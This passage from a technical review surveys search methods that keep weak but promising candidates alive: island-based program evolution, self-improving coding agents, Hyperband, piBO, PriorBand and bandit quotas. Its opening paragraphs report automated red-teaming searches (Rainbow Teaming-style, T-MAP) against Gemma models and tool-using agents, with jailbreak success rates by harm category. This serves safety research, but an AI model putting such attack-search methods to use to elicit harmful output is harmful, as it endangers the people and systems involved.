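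*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) ran a similar search against four generations of Google's Gemma models, with harm category as one of the axes. Most of the stored attacks failed here too. Between 12 and 34% succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 11% of the starting prompts. An earlier version of the paper reported 34 to 69% because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. One run stored no attacks in one of the harm categories, so defining a cell doesn't guarantee that the search will fill it.

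Keeping ineffective attacks uses up trials as well as storage, since a search like Rainbow Teaming spends extra trials on the weakest cells. Some of that work also helps the search in other cells. *T-MAP* (2026) reports tests on AI agents that use tools, with a grid of 64 cells and 300 prompts per search. Refining each cell's prompt separately produced fully successful attacks in 16% of cells on average. A search in the style of Rainbow Teaming, which borrows prompts from other cells, reached 33%, although in another 44% the agent used its tools without completing the harmful task. T-MAP's own search, which also analyses why attacks in both the source and target cells succeeded or failed, reached 58%.

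The Gemma results also give a good reason to keep unproductive cells. Misinformation attacks succeeded in only 7% of cases against the first generation and 17% against the second, but in 80% against the third. A team that had dropped the category after the first generation would have missed one of the third generation's two main weaknesses. The success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 83% against the third generation to 2% against the fourth. The exact figures are uncertain because Mitra ran each search only three times, and a stronger judge confirmed only six of the nine misinformation successes it checked. Still, the changes are large enough to suggest that a category's success rate against one model poorly predicts its success rate against the next.

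A failed cell is evidence against the theory behind it only if the search tried enough prompts there, and 300 prompts spread over 64 cells average fewer than five per cell. A team with one predicted failure to test should therefore add a category to an existing axis rather than add a new axis. An eleventh risk category would reduce the average number of trials per cell in Rainbow Teaming's grid by about 9%, while a new axis with only two values would halve it.

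## Program search with language models: separate populations and scoring by descendants

A grid like Rainbow Teaming's requires someone to name the kinds of candidate in advance. Researchers who evolve computer programs often can't do this because they don't know what kinds of solution exist. Many of their systems instead split the programs into populations, called islands, that evolve separately. An island can protect an unusual approach for a while, but how long depends on when the search compares the islands and how the language model changes the programs in them.

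### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. The user supplies a scoring function and a starting program, usually with a fixed skeleton in which only the critical part can change. One test problem was to find the largest cap set, a set of points in an n-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The skeleton adds points one at a time, and the search evolves only the function that decides which point to try next.

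FunSearch gives the language model two existing programs, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, and the model writes version 2. The evaluator runs the new program, and FunSearch stores it with its score unless the output is invalid or the program exceeds the time or memory limit. The published results took about a million samples from the model. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs found it.

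*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from functions of 10 to 20 lines to whole files with hundreds of lines. It uses stronger models and puts more feedback in the prompt, so thousands of samples are enough. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which was 56 years old.

AlphaEvolve can also test programs in stages of increasing difficulty, advancing only those with promising early results. This saves computing time, but an untuned program may never reach the test on which it would have done well. Time limits can have a similar effect. The evaluators in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, have a fixed time budget, so a method that needs longer to produce good results gets a low score.

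### Why FunSearch would delete a slow starter

Each of FunSearch's islands begins with a copy of the user's starting program. For every prompt, FunSearch picks an island uniformly at random, takes both parent programs from it, and stores the new program there. Every island therefore gets about the same number of trials, however badly its programs score. Within the island, scores affect which parents FunSearch picks. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature that sets how random the choice is. It then favours the shorter programs in the group, which may disadvantage a theory that takes more code to implement.

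Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by the score of their best program and deletes every program in the worse half. It restarts each deleted island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that this removes stuck populations and gives promising ones longer runs. That makes sense for islands that have stopped improving, but the rule uses only the current best score, not how fast it is rising.

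Suppose a search has ten islands, and a researcher starts one of them from a program based on a theory. On each of the other nine islands, the best score starts at 50, rises by 5 points an hour for four hours, and then rises by 1 point an hour. The theory island starts at 30, because nobody has tuned its program, but gains 6 points an hour. It would take the lead after just over seven hours. But at the four-hour reset it has 54 points while the others have 70, so FunSearch deletes its programs and restarts the island from an ordinary program.

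Giving the theory more islands wouldn't protect it, because if five of the ten islands used it, those five would be the bottom half and would be reset. Islands can also be lost by chance. If all ten were equally promising and chance decided the ranking, each would have a 50% chance of surviving one reset and a 12.5% chance of surviving three, although copies of its best program might remain on other islands.

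NEAT's limit on stagnation would spare this island because its best score is still rising. FunSearch could do the same by exempting the theory island from resets while its best score keeps rising. The exempt island would use a tenth of the trials, since the islands share them equally. If the theory is false and the island stalls, the exemption ends, which limits the number of wasted trials.

### Migration and the number of islands

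Many later systems exchange programs between islands instead of deleting whole populations. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes this arrangement in OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Each island keeps its own history and archive, and high-scoring programs periodically migrate between islands. In *RankEvolve*, Nian, Park and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better document-ranking formulas. They used three islands and sent the top 15% of each island's programs to its neighbours every 20 iterations.

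Migration never empties an island, but migrants that outscore the theory-based programs will become parents more often. RankEvolve reduces this effect in two ways. Each island has its own MAP-Elites grid, which sorts programs by length and by how much they differ from the rest, so a low-scoring program can keep its place if it has a cell to itself. The search also draws some parents uniformly at random, which gives weak programs at least a few trials.

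Some evidence suggests that badly timed migration does harm. The system in *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) gives each island a family of data transformations and transfers programs only when local progress stalls. In tests of other rules, transfers at fixed intervals wasted effort while islands were still improving. Transfers from randomly chosen islands did even worse, because they brought in unrelated transformations that disrupted populations adapted to their own approach. This suggests closing a theory island to migrants while it is still making progress. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) leaves the decision to the AI agent that runs each island, so the protection depends on the agent's judgment.

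*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) protects different approaches at the start of the search. It groups a pool of existing programs into clusters by similarity and gives each island its own cluster. It then replaces up to 30% of each cluster with strong programs from other clusters, but always keeps the cluster's own top 10%. A cluster of theory-based programs would therefore get an island, although this protection is guaranteed only during set-up. Later, if an island's archive stops changing, TurboEvolve requests more candidates per model call, up to seven. A stalled island therefore gets more trials, whereas FunSearch would probably delete it at one of the next resets.

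More islands don't reliably improve the result. *AdaEvolve* (2026) compares two fixed islands with five. On packing circles into a square, two islands averaged 2.619 and five averaged 2.589. On a signal-processing problem, five islands did better, with 0.609 against 0.551, but their scores had a spread of ±0.081, larger than the difference.

### When the model rewrites the idea

Islands and grids protect stored programs, but developing an idea requires the language model to rewrite it repeatedly. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested what repeated rewriting does on its own. They had a model modify a small program, then modify the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program regardless of what it did, so selection could not explain any loss of variety.

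The programs controlled an agent moving around a grid. One example makes the agent turn left if a wall is ahead and otherwise move forward, then turn right until it faces a resource. To compare structures, the team kept each program's conditions, loops and sequence of steps but replaced the actions, directions and sensor checks with generic labels. Changing "left" to "right" therefore gives a new program with the same structure.

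In the main experiment, the team ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. For comparison, they ran another 150 chains from the same starting programs with a classical mutation method, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with randomly generated code.

Over 300 steps, 87% of the language-model chains produced fewer than 20 different structures, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure already visited. The median chain produced about 10 structures. Chains with classical mutation produced about 143 structures and 270 different programs, so the programming language allowed much more variety. One typical language-model chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

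The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In 30 repeats of each, asking for "a small mutation" produced an average of 1.7 structures per chain, while asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140, about as many as classical mutation. A model that keeps the structure when asked for a small change is arguably just following instructions. But it is hard to control the number of structures through wording, because prompts with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results.

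Variety also depended on the model. Among seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure in a chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. Reasoning increased variety in both models the team tested with and without it, so current models may well converge less. This comparison had no repeats, and all the experiments used one small artificial language, so it's unclear how strong the effect is in ordinary code.

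Language models also fall back on familiar answers in searches that do select for quality. In *LLEMA*, Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues (2025) had models propose materials with particular properties and counted how many proposals were already in a standard database. The share was 95.3% for a model on its own and 58.3% when the model saw its earlier results. It fell to 25.3% in an evolutionary search with several islands, and to 16.6% in the full system, which adds chemistry rules from domain scientists. These versions differ in several ways, so the islands may not explain the whole decrease. Still, the last drop suggests that expert knowledge can steer a model away from what it has memorised.

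Reserving a separate population for an idea doesn't preserve the idea if the model rewrites it into a familiar form. Suppose a theory calls for an unusual term in a training method, and each rewrite has a 5% chance of replacing that term with a standard one. The term then has a 36% chance of surviving 20 successive rewrites and an 8% chance of surviving 50. If the standard term scores better at first, selection will speed up the loss. The population would still be labeled with the theory's name, but its programs would no longer test it, and a researcher might wrongly take their scores as evidence about the theory.

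Gurkan and colleagues mention several ways in which program searches counteract convergence. The ShinkaEvolve system, for example, uses novelty-based rejection, which discards proposals that are too similar to existing programs. This keeps out near-copies of the forms the model produces most often, but it doesn't restore an idea that rewriting has removed. It might also reject a theory-motivated change that affects only one line.

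A more direct safeguard is to prevent the search from changing the theory's central mechanism. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both let the user choose which parts of the code the search may edit, so a researcher could lock the mechanism and let the search tune everything around it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a fixed skeleton generally improved results, because the model didn't waste samples rebuilding known structure. They acknowledge that it may also rule out some good programs. The search can't repair a locked mechanism if it is flawed, but the scores are evidence about the mechanism the researcher meant to test.

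### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Exemptions and fixed code give an idea more time, but they don't identify which weak candidates could lead to strong ones. This problem is especially clear for coding agents that rewrite their own code, because an early change may help mainly by improving later changes.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with testing. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the code that lets it use tools. In each iteration, the system picks an agent, which analyses its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests this copy, the agent's child, on coding tasks.

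The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, however low its score. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, but it never reaches zero. As a simplification of the actual formula, suppose the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children then has a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.2, so the search is twice as likely to pick the lower-scoring agent.

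In a short run, a small chance of selection offers little protection. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, and an agent with a 0.5% chance of selection in each iteration has only a 33% chance of becoming a parent at least once in that time.

Over those 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The full system also beat two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in coding didn't help with later ones. The other had no archive, and each new agent built on the most recent one.

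The second comparison shows that an archive helps, but it's a weak test of whether keeping low-scoring agents helps, because a search without an archive also can't go back to its best agent after a bad change. A version that always built on the highest-scoring agent would have been a better comparison.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate of a lineage

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, questioned an assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, that agents with higher coding scores are also better at improving themselves. Across the agents in a finished search, they correlated each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA, a similar system. On Polyglot, it was 0.36 and 0.27, respectively.

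A correlation of 0.4 means that agents' own scores account for only about 16% of the variation in their descendants' best scores. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since the search tested many agents on only a few tasks. But noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because giving more weight to agents with more tests didn't consistently raise the correlation, and for the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench it fell to 0.29.

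The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. It adds up the tests that the whole clade has passed and divides by the number of tests the clade has taken. In this example, agent A is the better coder but agent B has the more promising lineage:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests passed | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| First descendant | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
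| Second descendant | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Whole clade | 15 of 30 (50%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The system then uses Thompson sampling, a method that chooses between options in proportion to the chance that each is best. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

where S and F are the clade's passed and failed tests, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and rises during the run, which makes the choice less random towards the end.

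The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides separately when to create agents and when to test them. It creates a new agent only if N^0.6 is at least the current number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents, or around 15 tests each on average. Agents that do well on their own tests get more tests than those that do badly.

The clade estimate predicted an agent's best descendant better than the agent's own score did. Its correlation was 0.51 on SWE-bench and 0.87 on Polyglot. With more weight on well-tested clades, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.63. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant. However, they calculated each method's correlation on agents from its own search, so the methods weren't predicting the same outcomes.

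The final agents differed less. All three systems started at 40% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% (34 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% (32) and SICA 50% (30). A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, and repeated errors stopped SICA from making further changes after it had used less than half its budget. On Polyglot, the three systems finished in the same order, with 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%.

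The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, but it also tested agents on a different schedule and ran more of the work in parallel, so these results don't show how much of the reduction came from scoring by descendants.

In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved a stronger starting agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested on 207 held-out tasks from a related benchmark, where the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. Most of the gain therefore carried over to tasks that the search had never used.

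### A new candidate has no descendants

Scoring by descendants helps a weak candidate only after it has produced some good descendants. Suppose a researcher adds a theory-based agent early in a run, when τ is close to 1. Before the agent takes any tests, its draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it beats agent B's draw 37.5% of the time. If the agent then passes only 2 of its first 10 tests, that chance falls to about 1%. Its clade still contains only itself, so a poor early result hurts the agent about as much as it would in an ordinary search.

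One remedy is a quota that guarantees the theory-based agent a few descendants before the search compares it with the others. Another is a prior weight. Every agent starts with a credit of one pass and one failure (the 1s in the formula), and a researcher could give the theory-based agent more. An extra 8 passes and 2 failures would raise its chance against agent B from 1% to about 18%. A false theory would get the same advantage, but the credit counts for less with every real test the agent and its descendants take.

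## PriorBand and πBO: expert beliefs in searches that stop weak candidates early

Thompson sampling, which the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses to choose parents, comes from work on bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it, so each play on one machine leaves fewer plays for the others. In one version of the problem, the gambler wants to win as much as possible over all the plays. In another, which is closer to automated research, the gambler only wants to find the best machine before the money runs out.

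People who tune neural networks have the second problem. Their candidates are combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Full training runs take a lot of compute, so many tuning methods stop weak candidates early. Some methods let an expert say beforehand which settings will probably work, and researchers have tested these methods with beliefs they knew to be good or bad.

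### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving gives every candidate a short trial, keeps the best fraction (not necessarily half), gives the survivors a longer trial, and repeats. *PriorBand* (Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that keeps a third each time and compares candidates after 3, 9, 27 and 81 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. If it starts with 27 candidates, it keeps 9, then 3, then 1. If the survivors continue from where they stopped, this takes 243 epochs, the same as three full runs. Training all 27 candidates in full would take 2,187 epochs.

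The saving depends on early scores predicting final ones. Suppose most candidates follow the first learning curve below, and a prior-motivated candidate follows the second:

| Accuracy after | 3 epochs | 9 epochs | 27 epochs | 81 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical candidate | 28% | 54% | 69% | 70% |
| Late improver | 9% | 26% | 57% | 86% |

The late improver would finish 16 points ahead, but successive halving drops it after 3 epochs.

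Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, each with new candidates and a later first cut. These runs are called brackets. In this example, the four brackets first compare candidates after 3, 9, 27 and 81 epochs. With Hyperband's usual sizes, they start with 27, 12, 6 and 4 candidates. The late improver is still behind after 27 epochs, so it can win only in the last bracket, which trains all 4 candidates in full. If it is equally likely to land in any of the 49 places, it has an 8% chance of being in that bracket.

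A researcher who suspects that a candidate will improve late can put it in the last bracket. This quota of one place uses about 8% of Hyperband's total training time.

Early scores predict final results better on some tasks than on others. For each of their benchmarks, Mallik and colleagues checked how well the ranking of candidates after a tenth of the training predicted the final ranking. Where the rank correlation was below 0.8, Hyperband generally had a smaller advantage over choosing settings at random and training every candidate in full.

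### πBO: a prior weight that fades

An expert's belief can also influence which settings the search tries. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) adds such a belief to Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next trial. The method fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested setting and how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into one number for how useful it would be to try that setting. The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which the setting should beat the best result so far. The search then tries the setting with the highest acquisition value.

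πBO multiplies this value by a prior weight that fades over time, so the search picks the setting x with the highest

α(x) · π(x)^(β/n)

Here α(x) is the acquisition value, π(x) is the expert's belief that x is the best setting, n is the number of the current step, and β expresses the expert's confidence. Suppose the expert considers one setting 100 times as likely to be best as another, and β is 10. The effective preference then changes as follows:

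| Step | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 10,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

At step 20, the search tries the setting that the expert disfavours only if its acquisition value is more than ten times as high. By step 100, the belief affects the choice only when the acquisition values are close. Before step 10, however, the exponent is above 1, which makes the preference stronger than the one the expert stated. Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of steps in their experiments, so a 100 to 1 preference falls to 1.6 to 1 by the end of a search of any length.

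πBO reduces the weight of the expert's prior on a fixed schedule, whatever the results are. In Bayesian model selection, a prior loses influence on the posterior odds only as evidence accumulates. πBO gives correct and false theories the same help at the start, and a correct theory whose candidates need 50 rounds of tuning has lost most of that advantage by the time the tuning is done.

The fading does guarantee that a bad prior can't hold back the search forever. Hvarfner and colleagues proved that πBO's worst-case error at step n is at most C times that of ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where

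C = (max π / min π)^(β/n)

The exponent approaches zero, so C approaches 1 and both searches converge at the same rate. The proof assumes that the search uses expected improvement, that the true function is as smooth as the statistical model requires, and that the model's smoothness parameters are fixed. It also assumes that π is above zero everywhere. An expert who gives a setting zero probability rules it out permanently, since zero to any positive power is zero.

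This guarantee is weak in a short search. For example, a search might have six hyperparameters, 50 steps and β = 5, with a bell-shaped prior centred on the middle of each range and a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. C is then about 163,000 at step 5 and still 3.3 at step 50.

Wrong priors did much less harm than this in the experiments. Hvarfner and colleagues placed a narrow prior on the worst region of each of three test problems, and after 100 steps πBO had about the same error as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Good priors produced large gains. On an image-classification task, πBO had a better result after 4 training runs than ordinary Bayesian optimisation had after 50. That prior came from published default settings, which other people had already tuned, so it contained a lot of information.

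Whether πBO recovers from a deceptive prior also depends on its statistical model. In *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025) ran πBO with such a prior for 500 trials. It recovered with Gaussian processes, the usual model, but not with random forests.

### PriorBand: expert beliefs in Hyperband

πBO trains every candidate in full. PriorBand brings the same kind of belief into Hyperband, which doesn't. The obvious way to do this is to draw half the candidates from the expert's prior and half at random. Mallik and colleagues tried this on a synthetic test function with three settings. Drawing every candidate from the prior was best when the prior was good, and ignoring the prior was best when it was misleading. The 50/50 split was fairly robust in both cases but never competitive with the best approach.

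PriorBand therefore adds a third source of candidates, which is the neighbourhood of the best candidate so far. To draw from it, the algorithm changes each setting of that candidate with a probability of 50%, usually by a modest amount. The share of candidates that it draws at random is

1/(1 + η^r)

where η is 3 if each cut keeps a third, and r is 0 for the bracket with the earliest first cut, 1 for the next, and so on. In the Hyperband example, this gives:

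| First comparison | Candidates | Random share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 epochs | 27 | 50% |
| 9 epochs | 12 | 25% |
| 27 epochs | 6 | 10% |
| 81 epochs | 4 | 3.6% |

The reasoning is that short trials let the search explore with little compute, while an expert's belief is about performance after full training and should be trusted most at that stage.

At first, the non-random part of each bracket comes from the prior. Once the search has used about as much training as the first bracket needs and has trained at least one candidate in full, PriorBand divides this part between the prior and the neighbourhood of the current best. It computes how probable the top candidates so far would be under each source, giving more weight to higher-ranked ones. Suppose the top three candidates have weights of 3, 2 and 1, with probability densities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 under the prior and 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 around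 the current best. The weighted totals are 2.4 for the prior and 3.9 for the current best, so in a bracket with a random share of 50%, the prior supplies 19% of the candidates and the neighbourhood of the current best 31%. A good prior keeps most of its share because the top candidates lie where the expert expected them.

Mallik and colleagues compared the methods on 12 benchmarks, including language modelling, translation and image classification, with 50 random seeds each. They predicted each run's result using models fitted to earlier training results, which takes much less compute than training. Each search had a budget of about 12 full runs. With a good prior, PriorBand did at least as well as Hyperband on every benchmark throughout the search. With a bad prior, centred on the worst of 50,000 randomly chosen settings, PriorBand started behind Hyperband but matched it by the end. An expert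 would have to be remarkably wrong to choose a worse prior, so the result is reassuring about bad priors, at least for searches of this length.

PriorBand helps an expert's suggestions enter the search but doesn't protect them from being cut. Each cut uses only the score, so the late improver is dropped after 3 epochs even if an expert suggested it. The last bracket is a partial exception. It has no cuts, and PriorBand fills nearly all of it from the prior and the neighbourhood of the current best candidate, so a few of the expert's suggestions get a full trial.

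PriorBand evaluates the prior using the top candidates at the longest trial length that has enough results. If a theory's candidates tend to improve late, early cuts leave few of them to reach that length before the last bracket runs, so the theory also loses part of its share of new candidates. Mallik and colleagues acknowledge that PriorBand has the same weakness as Hyperband when early scores predict final ones poorly.

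### Prior-Guided Successive Halving: when to stop

*Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (Hennig, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior for a different purpose. In Prior-Guided Successive Halving (PSH), the expert gives each candidate a prior mean, its expected performance after full training. After each round, the algorithm extrapolates every candidate's learning curve to the end of training and keeps the half with the best predicted performance. This could help a candidate that improves late, because its curve is still rising steeply when the others have levelled off, but only if the extrapolation is accurate.

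The prior means help to decide when the whole search can stop. For the leading candidate and one rival, the amount of training required is

(4RΣ/Δ²) · [ln(2R(K/2 − 1)/δ) − (ν₁ − ν₂)Δ/(2σ₀²)]

R is the number of rounds, K is the number of candidates, Σ is the uncertainty of the predictions, and δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong choice. Δ is the predicted gap between the leader and the rival, ν₁ and ν₂ are their prior means, and σ₀ is the expert's uncertainty. The search stops once it has done enough training for every remaining rival.

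With 256 candidates, 8 rounds and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 10.6. Suppose the predicted gap is 0.2, the prior favours the leader by 0.3 and σ₀ is 0.1. The second term is then 3, so the prior reduces the required training by 28%, or raises it by 28% if it favours the rival by the same amount. A high prior mean can therefore keep the search going while a late improver trails, but it has no effect on stopping once a cut has removed that candidate.

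It is less clear whether prior means also affect the cuts. The algorithm ranks candidates by predictions that start from the prior, which suggests that they do. But Hennig and colleagues describe a PSH run as an ordinary successive halving run that ends sooner, which is true only if the prior doesn't change the cuts.

In tests by Hennig and colleagues, a good prior saved about 80% of the training on a synthetic benchmark and 35% on LCBench, a collection of real learning curves, with little or no loss of quality. They built this prior from the candidates' true final ranking, so a real expert, who wouldn't know that ranking, would save less.

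They argue that a misleading prior can't do harm because the search never exceeds its original budget. The budget limits the amount of training but doesn't guarantee a good result. If a wrong prior favours the current leader, the formula lowers the requirement and the search may stop too soon. This might explain why only about 12% of runs ended with a candidate close to the best when they added the stopping rule to Hyperband and used a prior that ranked the candidates in reverse. The share was clearly higher with the other priors.

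Accurate priors can cause early stopping too. When Hennig and colleagues combined PSH with PriorBand, the prior based on the true ranking cut the budget from about 1,100 evaluations to 830, but the gap to the best candidate doubled, from about 0.015 to 0.03.

### Checking a prior against early results

Other methods try to detect a misleading prior and reject it. Fehring and colleagues' DynaBO lets an expert add new priors during a search, and each prior's influence fades with the time since it was added. Before accepting a prior, DynaBO samples settings from the region the prior favours and from around the current best setting. It compares optimistic estimates of their performance and rejects the prior if its region looks worse by more than a chosen threshold (0.15 in the main experiments). Because the estimates are optimistic, DynaBO is less likely to reject a prior for favouring an unexplored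 region.

This check helped against deceptive priors on every task except a language-modelling one, where it often failed to detect them. On two tasks, DynaBO also rejected good priors so readily that πBO, which accepts any prior, performed better until the expert supplied a second prior. Fehring and colleagues suggest using the check as a warning that the expert can overrule, which seems sensible given these errors.

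*DisCoMBO* (Seng, Wittelsbach and Kersting, 2026) instead models which settings tend to go with high scores and gives each suggestion a conformance score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means the suggestion would be very unusual among settings that perform as well as the current best. The search ignores suggestions that score below a threshold. On two tasks, this test separated good priors from misleading ones more accurately than DynaBO's check after 10, 20 and 30% of the budget. The search also recovered when Seng and colleagues forced it to accept a misleading prior, because with each step it becomes less likely to use a prior.

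Both checks put prior-motivated candidates at risk because they test the prior against early results. If those results are misleading, a check may reject the belief that would have corrected them. The conformance score looks riskier because it penalizes unfamiliar settings, while DynaBO's check favors them. DisCoMBO did well in its tests, but the good priors there concerned only a few settings of a known kind. The checks would be more likely to reject a prior from a theory that recommends something unlike all the current leaders.

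### HapBO: beliefs in ordinary language

Few experts can write down a probability distribution over six or more settings. HapBO, introduced in *HAPBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026), lets them describe their beliefs in words. A language model translates the description into statements in a fixed vocabulary, such as which values are good or which settings interact. A program then converts these statements into a prior π between 0 and 1 and a trust level α between 0.1 and 0.9. The trust level is higher for beliefs from a human expert than for those from the language model.

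HapBO multiplies the acquisition value by

1 − α + απ(x)

This weight doesn't fade, but it always stays between 0.1 and 1, so even at the highest level of trust, the prior can't create a preference of more than 10 to 1. In the earlier example, πBO's preference was far stronger until step 20 and weaker afterwards.

Giroux and colleagues also proved a limit on the long-run damage from a bad prior when the search uses expected improvement and the scores have no noise. The error bound grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α(1 − π*)), where π* is the prior's value at the true best setting. With α at 0.9, the bound grows by a factor of up to 10 if π* is 0 and up to 1.8 if π* is 0.5. If π* is 1, the prior does not raise the bound, however wrong it is about other settings.

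On 40 tuning tasks, HapBO's final error averaged 0.0026 above the best possible, compared with 0.0092 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. About two-thirds of the difference came from tasks that tuned random forests, and the two methods performed almost equally on two of the five model types. When the prior pointed to the worst known setting for each task, HapBO fell behind at first and then largely recovered. Giroux and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading prior can still hurt when the budget is small.

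The source of the belief mattered in another of their tests, which used recordings from rats. The task was to find where to stimulate the motor cortex to get the strongest response from a particular muscle. A prior based only on the language model's own knowledge did no better than no prior. After a human expert added one informative sentence, the search matched the final result of ordinary Bayesian optimisation in less than half as many trials.

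### Guaranteeing each option a minimum share

Some bandit algorithms protect options without using a prior. Before each trial, the algorithm checks whether any option has received less than its guaranteed share of the trials so far. If one has, the algorithm tries it. Otherwise it chooses as usual. An option therefore keeps getting trials even after a run of unlucky results.

The usual measure of the cost is regret, the number of successes lost compared with always choosing the best option. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and a theory-backed one only 20%, so each trial of the weaker option loses 0.4 successes on average. A good ordinary algorithm tries the weaker option less and less often, and its regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of trials. A fixed guarantee of 2% makes regret grow in direct proportion to the number of trials:

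| Total trials | Regret without a guarantee | Regret with a 2% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 11 | 80 |
| 100,000 | about 14 | 800 |

A guarantee that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of trials so far, avoids this. The total number of guaranteed trials then also grows with the logarithm of t, but the gaps between them become long later in the search.

Regret matters most when every trial counts, as in medicine or advertising. Failures matter less in a search that only needs the best method at the end, and a 2% guarantee diverts at most 2% of its trials. But 2% of 150 trials is three, which may be enough to correct one unlucky score but probably not to develop a difficult idea. Ordinary bandit algorithms also assume that an option's success rate stays the same, whereas an untuned method needs its extra trials for tuning.

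### When the candidates are research ideas

The tuning methods all search a space where the range of every setting is known in advance, so an expert can assign a belief to each setting and PriorBand can sample the whole range at random. In alignment search, nobody can list every possible training method beforehand. Random ideas would have to come from something like a language model, which tends to return to familiar forms, so they would be a weaker defence against a wrong prior. πBO's guarantee wouldn't apply either, because it requires some belief in every possible candidate, including those nobody has thought of.

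πBO and DynaBO predict how untested settings will perform from the results of similar ones. This works for learning rates, where a result at 0.0010 is a good guide to 0.0011, but two training methods can differ by one line of code and perform very differently. PSH depends less on similarity, since it models each learning curve separately and needs only one prior mean per candidate, which a researcher could provide for 50 ideas in an afternoon. But an idea's score rarely follows a smooth curve as the idea is developed. It may stay near zero until someone fixes a bug and then jump, which extrapolating from the earlier scores would not predict.

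The way a prior weight fades also needs to change. Suppose a search divides 100 steps equally among 20 ideas. Each idea has had only five trials, but πBO with β = 10 has already reduced a 100 to 1 preference to 1.6 to 1. It would make more sense to fade the weight according to each idea's own trials, as with the extra credit in the Huxley-Gödel Machine example.

Fehring and colleagues acknowledge that tests in this field mostly use artificial priors, which researchers construct from results they already have. πBO's best result used defaults that other people had tuned. A theory about a new alignment method has no such record behind it, and these tests don't show how accurately people or models can judge untested research ideas. When that accuracy is unknown, a fixed limit like HapBO's is probably safer than πBO's strong early preference, because an overconfident expert can't push the preference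 past 10 to 1.

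## The Bayesian machine scientist: ranking explanations by fit and prior probability

πBO and HapBO leave the designer to decide how much an expert's belief counts and for how long. Probability theory settles this when the candidates are explanations and each one gives a probability for every possible result. For two explanations A and B and data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

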